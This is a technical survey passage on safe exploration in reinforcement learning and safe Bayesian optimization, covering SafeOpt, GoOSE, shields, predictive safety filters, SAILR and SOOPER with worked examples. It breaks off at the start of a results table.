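As and colleagues also compared LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five models instead of taking the highest estimates. LAMBDA generally found safer and more rewarding policies, and the averaging version failed to solve PointButton1. Averaging removes both optimism about reward and pessimism about cost, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the constraints during learning, and suggest building in prior knowledge of which states are unsafe.

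### When the safety limit is uncertain

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the budget. But the designer of a self-driving car may not know the speed limit in a foreign country, and researchers testing a new drug don't know the highest safe dose. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies agents that also have to estimate the limit. At each step, the agent receives a noisy sample of the limit, along with the reward and the safety signal.

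Their algorithm, SPOT, averages these samples over a window that covers a fixed fraction of the episodes so far, and puts a confidence interval around the average. If the estimated budget is 5 and the interval's half-width is 1, a pessimistic agent limits its cost to 4, an optimistic one allows 6, and the designer can choose a value in between. Even in its pessimistic setting, SPOT is pessimistic only about the budget. It estimates everything else optimistically, including how well a policy meets the constraint.

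Zuo and He prove that regret and the signed sum of violations both grow with the square root of the number of episodes, whichever end of the interval the agent uses. They conclude that pessimism reduces both violations and reward. Their bounds support the claim about reward better than the claim about violations. Pessimism multiplies one term in the regret bound by up to $\sqrt{SA/f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of past episodes in the window. With $S = 5$ states, $A = 2$ actions and a full window, this maximum is about 3.2. But with a single constraint, the optimistic and pessimistic violation bounds differ mainly by a term that is no larger than another term found in both. The pessimistic setting also requires a policy that satisfies the pessimistic limit by some margin, and such a policy may not exist while the interval is wide.

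The growing window discards old samples slowly. If it covers the most recent half of the episodes and the limit changes at episode 1,000, samples of the old limit stay in the average until about episode 2,000. An agent could therefore be pessimistic about the noise in its samples and still use a limit that is too loose.

### Optimism about cost as well

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can learn better if it is optimistic about cost too. Their agents limit the CVaR of cost, which allows less of the mixing that helps OptPess-LP. Suppose a safe policy always costs 4, the limit is 5 and an untried policy could cost 20. If the limit applies to expected cost, the agent can follow the untried policy in one episode in 16. If it applies to CVaR, taken here as the average cost of the worst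 5% of episodes, the agent can do so in only one in 320.

McCarthy and colleagues show the resulting problem in a simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route has an expected cost of 4.7, within the limit of 5, but the worst 5% of trips cost 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long route. In many runs, though, a standard risk-averse method called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate.

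Their method, ORAC, trains several critics to predict the distribution of costs. While exploring, it lowers the predicted costs by a multiple of the critics' disagreement. If two critics put the long route's cost at 4 and 8, their average of 6 is over the limit, but with a multiple of 1, ORAC uses 4 and tries the route. It still judges a policy by its worst outcomes, so like Keramati and colleagues' agent, it is both optimistic and risk-averse. ORAC then shifts its exploratory actions towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, by an amount that declines to zero over training. It learns the policy for deployment as WCSAC does.

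With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. The overall difference, 18 of 20 runs against 9, is unlikely to be luck. However, the researchers had to add a small reward in one corner of the maze because agents in early experiments didn't explore the long route enough. The results on larger tasks were less clear. The table covers CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use, and two robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. "Worst-case cost" is the average cost over the worst episodes, using the fraction shown in the table.

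| Task | Worst fraction | Cost limit | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC worst-case cost | ORAC worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn | 5% | 720 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

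ORAC met the limit in four of the five cases and WCSAC in two. However, most differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the fourth row, ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC but exceeded the limit by more.

The maze result is good evidence that overestimating cost can cause lock-in. It is weaker evidence that agents should be optimistic about cost, because the main experiments compare ORAC only with WCSAC and a risk-neutral method, neither of which explores optimistically. An agent that was optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost might also have found the long route. Without that comparison, the benefit of ORAC's optimism about cost remains uncertain.

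The costs in the table also come from tests of the final policies, so they don't include harm done during exploration. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC is meant to produce safe policies at deployment and doesn't guarantee safe exploration. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on hardware, optimism about cost would send the robot towards the actions whose costs it knows least about. If the robot has a baseline whose expected cost is below the budget, it can get some of the same information by mixing while keeping its expected cost within the budget. As future work, McCarthy and colleagues propose an agent that switches between optimism and caution during training, depending on whether it is meeting its constraints.

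## Safe Bayesian optimization and the growth of the safe set

Mixing keeps the expected cost within budget, but the robot can still crash in an episode where it follows the uncertain policy. If even one crash is unacceptable, the agent has to know that a policy is safe before trying it. It can know this only if it can learn about the new policy from its tests of other policies.

Safe Bayesian optimization is built on this idea. Bayesian optimization methods look for the best input to an unknown function in few tests, and the safe versions try to avoid harmful inputs during the search. The input might be the settings of a drone's controller or of a device that stimulates a patient's brain.

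### Error bars that carry over to similar inputs

In the two-arm example, pulling A left B's interval unchanged. A Gaussian process links the options instead. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Most kernels give a higher number for inputs that are closer. After $t$ noisy tests, the process gives every input $x$ an estimate and a variance:

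$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $y_t$ is the vector of measured values, $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of tested inputs, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each tested input, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance.

Suppose the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$ for inputs a distance $d$ apart, and every estimate starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If an exact measurement at one input gives a value of 1, the estimate at a distance of 0.5 from that input becomes 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 2, it becomes 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the agent has learned almost nothing there.

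The agent's confidence set for the value at $x$ is the interval $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. The multiplier $\beta_t$ must be large enough that the intervals contain the true values at every input and in every round.

### SafeOpt, step by step

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015. An input is safe if its value $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The designer supplies an initial safe set $S_0$ and a smoothness limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, which means that the values at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between them. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, restate the algorithm. In each round $t$, it does the following:

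1. It calculates a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$ for every input, and intersects each interval with the earlier ones so that no interval ever widens.
2. It certifies every input $x'$ for which some already certified $x$ satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. These inputs form the safe set $S_t$.
3. It finds the possible maximizers, which are the certified inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in $S_t$.
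4. It finds the possible expanders, which are the certified inputs $x$ with $u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some $x'$ outside $S_t$. A good enough result at such an input would certify a new one.
5. It tests whichever possible maximizer or expander has the widest interval.

SafeOpt is therefore pessimistic about which inputs are safe and optimistic about which of them are worth testing.

### A worked example

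Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller with one setting, its gain. The controller is safe if its score is at least 0, and the score changes by at most 1 per unit of gain. The engineer knows only that a gain of 0 is safe. Unknown to the engineer, the score starts at 2.0 and changes in straight lines, falling to 0.5 at a gain of 3 and rising to 3.0 at 5.5. It then falls again, is below 0 between 8.5 and 9.5, and climbs to 4.0 at 13.5. For simplicity, suppose each test gives an interval that extends 0.2 on either side of the true score.

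The agent tests a gain of 0 and gets a lower bound of 1.8 on the score. The score can fall by at most 1 per unit of gain, so the agent certifies every gain up to 1.8 as safe. The score is most uncertain at the far end of this range, where its confidence interval might run from 0 to 2.5. A score of 2.5 there would certify gains up to 4.3, so the agent tests a gain of 1.8. This test gives a lower bound of 0.9, which extends the safe set to 2.7.

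At a gain of 2.7, the interval for the score might run from 0 to 1.5. This gain can't be the best, because a gain of 0 scores at least 1.8. An agent that only looked for the best certified gain would have no reason to test 2.7 and would settle on 0. SafeOpt tests it because a score of 1.5 would certify gains up to 4.2. If the interval stays widest at the far end, the run continues as follows.

| Gain tested | Interval after the test | Certified up to |
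|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 to 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 1.80 | 0.90 to 1.30 | 2.70 |
| 2.70 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 3.15 |
| 3.15 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 3.60 |
| 3.60 | 0.90 to 1.30 | 4.50 |
| 4.50 | 1.80 to 2.20 | 6.30 |
| 6.30 | 2.00 to 2.40 | 8.30 |

The tests at 2.70 and 3.15, which are examples of expansion, give low scores, but without them the agent would never reach the peak at 5.5. Unlike an optimistic bandit agent, SafeOpt also tries inputs known to be mediocre, because testing them may show that other inputs are safe.

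### What SafeOpt guarantees

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extend SafeOpt to several safety constraints and prove the guarantee for that case. With one constraint and a threshold of 0, suppose an agent knew the values in a set $S$ to within $\varepsilon$. It could then certify

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x' : f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0 \text{ for some } x \in S\}.$$

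Applying this step repeatedly to $S_0$ until it adds no new inputs gives the safely reachable set $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every input the agent tests is safe, and after a finite number of tests, the certified input with the highest lower bound has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The proof requires a finite set of inputs, and its bound on the number of tests grows with the number of safely reachable inputs and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

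In the example, the safely reachable set for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ runs from 0 to 8.3, and its best score is 3.0. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the set stops at 2.8 because the scores at inputs near 3 are too low to allow for the larger error. The best score in that set is 2.0, so the coarser measurement lowers the best achievable score by a third.

The guarantee doesn't cover the gain of 13.5, which scores 4.0. Even an agent that knew every score on the near side exactly couldn't certify any gain above 8.5. The engineer could physically switch the controller straight from 5.5 to 13.5, but the agent can't learn from tests on the near side that this is safe. An engineer who already knew that a gain of 12 was safe could add it to $S_0$, and the agent would then expand the safe set from both places.

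### Expansion with a goal

SafeOpt may expand the safe set in places that don't matter. Suppose the agent has found the peak at a gain of 5.5, with a lower bound of 2.8, and every gain above 8 has an upper bound below 2.8. Testing those higher gains can't change its choice, but SafeOpt keeps testing near 8.3 as long as a good result might enlarge the safe set. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this expansion "undirected". With two or more settings to tune, the safe set has a longer boundary and SafeOpt wastes more tests.

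*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposes GoOSE, which expands the safe set only when a decision depends on it. GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that ignores safety, such as one that picks the input with the highest upper bound. It keeps a pessimistic set of inputs it has certified and an optimistic set of inputs it might still certify.

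The optimizer proposes an input from the optimistic set. If the pessimistic set also contains it, the agent tests it. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by their relevance to the proposal, for example by how short a path from each one to the proposal would be. It then finds the highest-ranked input that a test inside the safe set could immediately certify, and runs the most uncertain of those tests. GoOSE repeats this until it either certifies the proposal or drops it from the optimistic set. If it drops the proposal, the optimizer proposes another input.

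Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe with high probability whatever ranking it uses, so a poor ranking wastes tests but doesn't make the agent less safe. They also prove that GoOSE needs no more safety tests than a worst-case bound for exploring the whole reachable set. On randomly drawn functions, GoOSE reached low regret sooner than SafeOpt and StageOpt, a variant that finishes expanding before it optimizes. The advantage was larger with two inputs than with one.

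### States that the agent can reach and leave

In an MDP, the agent has to travel between states, and a safe state may lie behind unsafe ones or have no safe way out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift. The paper defines a policy as safe if the agent can return home with at least a chosen probability whenever someone recalls it.

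Labelling states as safe or unsafe isn't enough to define safety, because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy and of an unsafe one that repeats it too often. Requiring that some way home exists isn't enough either. Suppose the agent believes that the way back is either up or down, with equal probability, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. A route home exists in both cases, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

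Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. It replaces the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty. In the up-or-down case, the average chance of getting home and the penalty are both 0.5, so the calculation scores the return as 0 even though it would succeed half the time. The agent stays safe but may refuse some trips that meet the original definition.

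SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2016, brings the return condition into SafeOpt. It assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and doesn't know which states are safe. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write the condition as

$$X_t^- = S_t^- \cap R_{\text{reach}}(X_{t-1}^-) \cap \bar R_{\text{ret}}(S_t^-, X_{t-1}^-).$$

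The set $S_t^-$ contains the states that pass SafeOpt's lower-bound test. The agent adds a state from $S_t^-$ to its pessimistic safe space $X_t^-$ only if it can reach the state in one step from the previous safe space and return to that space through only states in $S_t^-$. Replacing the lower bounds with upper bounds gives an optimistic safe space $X_t^+$ of states that may still turn out to be safe.

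The SNO-MDP algorithm first expands the pessimistic space and then explores optimistically for reward inside it. To avoid expanding for too long, it can plan for a hypothetical task in which every state in the optimistic space is safe, and rewards take their lowest plausible values inside the pessimistic space and their highest plausible values outside it. If the best plan for this task stays inside the pessimistic space, the agent stops expanding, because no uncertified state offers enough reward to justify going there. A more practical version also accounts for how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but it loses the guarantee of near-optimal reward while keeping the safety guarantee.

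Both groups simulated a Mars rover that must avoid slopes above 25 degrees. In 64 scenarios, GoOSE found a path to its goal with 30% as many samples as SafeMDP, which explores without a goal. An earlier goal-directed method, SafeExpOpt-MDP, used 38% as many and had a far lower travel cost, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Wachi and Sui compared rewards on one 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain, as a share of what an agent would earn if it knew all the safety values and rewards.

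| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, full expansion | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. SafeMDP's low score is unsurprising because it doesn't optimize for reward. The gap between the two versions of SNO-MDP, which scored 0.49 and 0.78, is more informative because they differ only in when they stop expanding the safe set.

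### Tuning a real quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their version of SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned two gains for a one-metre change of position. Its search range included gains that would have crashed the drone. The safety threshold excluded settings that performed significantly worse than the initial ones. Over 30 flights, the algorithm found a much faster and smoother response without testing a setting below the threshold.

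In another experiment, which tuned a more sophisticated controller, a safety constraint based only on tracking error failed to prevent a serious crash. The algorithm had moved towards aggressive settings that tracked the target closely but amplified measurement noise. The researchers stopped the experiment and added a second constraint, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm then found a better controller without violating either constraint. A safety certificate covers only the quantity the designer chose to measure, and tracking error was a poor measure of the danger here.

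The algorithm also used results from circular flights at 1 metre per second to find safe settings for higher speeds. It raised the speed step by step to 1.8 metres per second, beyond which it could no longer meet the limit on tracking error.

These experiments show that the method can work on hardware, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. Even if the 30 flights counted as independent trials, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per flight. To make the algorithm practical, the researchers also dropped the smoothness limit, relied on the Gaussian process alone to certify settings, and fixed the multiplier $\beta_t$ at 2. Without the smoothness limit, the safety proof still holds, but the proof of full expansion no longer applies. Fixing the multiplier is more serious, because the safety proof depends on its value.

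### When the error bars are too narrow

A commonly used formula for a valid multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\right)},$$

where $R$ measures the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ tests could give about the function. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that match the kernel. This norm measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. With the kernel used earlier, a function that equals 1 at two inputs 0.5 apart can have a norm as low as 1.03. If it equals 1 at one of them and −1 at the other, its norm is at least 4.1.

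The formula often gives intervals so wide that the agent can't explore. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of used a shortcut instead, commonly a fixed multiplier of 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues used 3 for GoOSE and wrote that this ensures safety in practice.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets and checked whether intervals with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe input.

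For functions with a norm of 10, the formula gives a valid multiplier of at least 10, so a multiplier of 2 makes the intervals at most a fifth as wide as valid ones. Smoother functions would cause fewer violations, which may explain the successful flights. But a user can't find out by trial and error whether a function is smooth enough, because SafeOpt is meant for tasks in which even the first violation does damage.

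The first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, replaces $\gamma_{t-1}$ with a quantity calculated from the inputs the agent has actually tested. This restores the guarantee with narrower intervals than the usual formula gives. But the agent still needs $B$, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is currently no way to derive it from typical engineering knowledge. An engineer may know a motor's top speed, for example, but that doesn't provide a bound on an RKHS norm. As *PACSBO* (2024) explains, a bound that is too high makes the agent overly cautious, and one that is too low can make it explore unsafely.

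### Doing without the complexity bound

One response is to estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* proposes. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves that the resulting algorithm is safe, whereas earlier work guaranteed only the estimate of the norm. Measurements alone can only give a lower bound on the norm, which measures how complex the function is. For example, exact measurements of 1 and −1 at inputs 0.5 apart prove that the norm is at least 4.1. No finite number of measurements can prove that it is at most 5, because the function may vary sharply between the tested inputs. Any upper estimate therefore needs an assumption about the function at inputs the agent hasn't tested, which is where a mistake would do harm.

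Fiedler and colleagues instead certify inputs without a norm bound. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), uses the smoothness limit that SafeOpt already required. In the gain example, if a test gives 2.0 and the error is at most 0.2, then every gain within 1.8 units is safe. This calculation doesn't use the kernel, so a wrong kernel can make the search inefficient but can't make a certificate wrong. In their simulations, LoSBO was safe and outperformed the best existing methods on several classes of functions. A related algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, handles moderately many settings at once. SafeOpt struggles there because it needs a grid, and a grid with 20 values for each of six settings has 64 million points.

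This seems the better remedy for physical systems, because an engineer can check a limit on the rate of change against the machine. It still requires prior knowledge. If the score in the example could change by 2 per unit of gain instead of 1, the gain of 1.8 that the agent certified after its first test could score as low as −1.8. The agent also can't safely estimate the limit as it goes, because it would need measurements from inputs it hasn't yet certified.

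SafeOpt aims for no violations, which requires assuming that the kernel fits the function and that the norm bound is correct. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) weakens this goal instead of the assumptions. It lets the designer choose a tolerable share of unsafe tests and adjusts the intervals according to the results so far. At a rate of 5%, five of an agent's 100 tests may be unsafe. This is acceptable if a violation only spoils an experiment, but not if it injures a patient.

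## Shields and backup controllers

GoOSE lets an ordinary optimizer propose inputs and checks their safety separately. Engineers use the same separation for systems that act step by step. A learner, often an optimistic one, proposes an action. A pessimistic checker approves it if a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the backup controller takes over. Safety depends on the checker and the backup, so the learner can be complex, half-trained or wrong.

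### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha described this arrangement in a 2001 paper on control software. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, explains that Sha's Simplex architecture combines a simple, highly reliable controller with one that performs better but fails more often, so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. A switch hands control to the simple controller when a safety check fails.

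According to Foo's presentation of *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that reliability comes from a simple core that protects the critical functions, not from having many different components. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* give the usual formula, $e^{-\lambda t}$, for the chance that a component with failure rate $\lambda$ lasts for time $t$. If a complex controller fails on average once in 1,000 hours and a simple one once in 100,000, the complex controller has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure and the simple one has a 99% chance. Three independent complex controllers that decide by majority vote do worse than one, at 31%. A complex controller backed up by the simple one has at least a 99% chance of keeping its critical functions for the same 1,000 hours, provided that the switch works and acts early enough.

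Simplex doesn't need a model of the complex controller, but its designers must know the physical system well enough to calculate which states the simple controller can recover from. Simplex checks whether the system is about to leave those states, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that calculation is.

### Shields built from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a program to derive the check from formal rules. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at every moment or over the next few steps. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do.

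In one example, a learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner doesn't know how energy use depends on the water level. The abstraction contains only the possible flows, which are 1 to 2 litres a second in when the valve is open and 0 to 1 litres a second out.

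The program treats this as a game. The environment may do anything the abstraction permits, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program finds every state from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions guaranteed to keep the system in those states. The tank's game has 602 states. Its shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again. A check that acted only at 99 litres would be too late if the valve had just opened.

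Shielding is worst-case pessimism, with the abstraction in place of a confidence set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks a rule while the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything seen so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out.

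A shield can act before the learner, by listing the safe actions, or after it, by replacing unsafe choices. The second kind works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. In simulations, a shielded car learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when a submarine must surface, without changing the score. The shields for the car, the tank and two grid worlds took two seconds or less to build. But these were small problems with simple rules, and in the grid worlds the abstraction of the environment was exact.

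### Predictive safety filters

A robot arm or a car has continuous positions and speeds, and working out every safe state in advance is often impractical. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, instead search for one safe plan from the current state, and repeat the search at every step. Their predictive safety filter needs a statistical model of the dynamics, which can come from data, and a terminal safe set $\mathcal S$, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. In its simplest form, with a perfect model $f$, it solves

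$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_{\text{learner}} - u_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in \mathbb X,\quad u_i\in\mathbb U,\quad x_N \in \mathcal S.$$

The plan starts at the current state $x_0$, keeps every state and input within the limits $\mathbb X$ and $\mathbb U$, and reaches the terminal set within $N$ steps. The filter applies the plan's first input, $u_0$. If a safe plan can start with the learner's proposal, $u_0$ equals the proposal. Otherwise, $u_0$ is the closest input that can start a safe plan. If the filter finds no plan, it follows the rest of its last successful plan and then switches to the terminal controller.

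Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall 70 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The learner proposes to hold its speed for a second. This would leave 50 metres, so the filter allows it. A second later the learner proposes to hold its speed again, which would leave only 30 metres. The filter instead slows the car to about 17.7 metres per second over the next second, the smallest change that still lets it stop in time.

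When the model is uncertain, the filter plans for a range of possible paths around the predicted one and tightens the limits to allow for them. If the car's data allowed any braking strength from 3 to 5, a pessimistic filter would have to plan with 3. The car would then need 67 metres to stop, so the filter would start braking almost at once. Wabersich and Zeilinger guarantee that the system meets all its limits at all times, with a probability no lower than the designer chooses. This guarantee is stricter than a budget for expected cost, and it holds for any learner and any task.

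### SAILR

Shields and filters both judge whether an action is safe. SAILR, an algorithm from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, judges how much riskier it is than letting the backup act. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the backup $\mu$, with later failures discounted. SAILR intervenes if

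$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the backup acts immediately and $\eta$ is a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, an action with a 10% risk triggers the backup if the backup's own risk is 2%. If the backup's risk is already 60%, the learner may take an action with a 62% risk. A rule that blocked every action above a fixed risk would hand control to a backup that could hardly help.

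The learner trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on a modified problem in which each intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1. The aim is a policy that stays safe after engineers remove the backup. Wagener and colleagues prove that if this policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the modified problem, its reward falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P + \varepsilon,$$

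where $P$ is the discounted probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the most any policy can earn is 100. If $P$ is 10%, the bound allows a loss of 20, and more training on the same modified problem doesn't reduce it.

The probability that the policy becomes unsafe exceeds the backup's estimated risk by at most $(\eta + \sigma)/(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the threshold and $\sigma$ allows for errors that make the risk estimate too low. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of 5% adds 5 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. At the same $\gamma$, $\eta + \sigma$ must be at most 0.0001 to add no more than one percentage point.

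In simulations with a point robot and a two-legged "half-cheetah", SAILR had far fewer violations during training than CPO and methods that penalize cost with a Lagrange multiplier. One version for the half-cheetah used a simple rule that blocked actions based on the predicted height of part of the robot's body after each action. The robot had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the backup. Wagener and colleagues think this was probably because the robot could still reach some states where the rule would block every action. The learner could then collect reward on the way to such a state and incur the penalty at the end. A backup that planned several steps ahead avoided this problem.

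### SOOPER's switching rule

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which uses the backup as a source of reward as well as safety. The backup is a prior policy that designers train in a simulator or on recorded data before the agent starts learning online. They train it pessimistically, so that it should meet the budget under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. In the simulator experiments, for example, training raised the cost wherever randomly varied simulators predicted different next states.

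The agent learns a model that predicts the next state, with an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. It then estimates the prior policy's future cost as

$$\bar Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\Big)\right],$$

where the first action is the learner's proposal $a$, and the prior policy chooses all later ones. The term with $\lambda$ makes the estimate pessimistic by charging extra for every visit to a state where the model is uncertain. This is much easier to calculate than the worst case over all plausible models, and for a large enough $\lambda$ it is provably at least as high.

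At step $t$, the agent adds this estimate to the discounted cost $C_t$ that it has already incurred in the episode. It takes the learner's action if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_n(s_t,a_t) < \tau,$$

and the prior policy's action otherwise. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget $\tau$ is 10 and the cost so far is 4. The agent may take an action with a predicted further cost of 5, because the total is 9. A predicted cost of 7 brings the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. If 3 of those 7 units came from uncertainty, halving the uncertainty would lower the total to 9.5 and the agent could take the same action.

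The first theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The proof works forward through the episode. The prior policy is within budget at the start, and the agent approves an action only if switching to the prior policy immediately afterwards would keep the expected cost within budget. When the agent rejects an action, it can therefore fall back on the prior policy, a continuation it has already checked. The check averages over random disturbances, so the cost of an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

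### Planning up to the point where the backup takes over

Between episodes, the learner trains inside the learned model, where it can make dangerous mistakes without doing harm. Each simulated episode ends where the prior policy would take over in reality, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. If the learner has collected 30 units of reward and the estimate is 40, the episode is worth 70. The learner therefore has a reason to avoid the takeover if it can safely earn more than 70 another way.

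It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain,

$$\left(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\right)\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The first part encourages the agent to look for higher reward. The second rewards expanding the safe set, because data about uncertain states can lower $\bar Q_n$ and so bring more policies within the safety limit. The second part fades more slowly over an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it retains 37% of its initial weight after 200 steps, compared with 13% for the first. A single objective covers both reward and safe-set expansion, which many earlier methods handle in separate phases.

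The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes. It is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that about $N\log N$ observations could give about the dynamics. The proof splits the regret into the loss from imperfect planning and the loss from calling on the prior policy when the best policy would have been safe. Both shrink as the model improves. The bound is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, so it depends heavily on how smooth the dynamics are. SAILR's guarantee covers only the final policy, while this one also limits how much reward the agent loses as it learns.

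Both theorems assume a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, an assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticized in safe Bayesian optimization. The theorems also require that from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is hard to achieve with a policy trained in an imperfect simulator, because the learner may take the robot to states that the prior policy would never visit on its own.

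The $\lambda$ in the proof can also be very large. With four state variables, $\gamma = 0.99$, costs up to 1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and a noise level of 0.1, $\lambda$ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 6 to the predicted cost. In their tests, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting and measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, so the experiments test the design more than the theorems.

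### How SOOPER performed

The main tests used five simulated tasks. The researchers trained each prior policy on dynamics that differed from those in the test.

| Task | Safety limit | Difference in dynamics |
|---|---|---|
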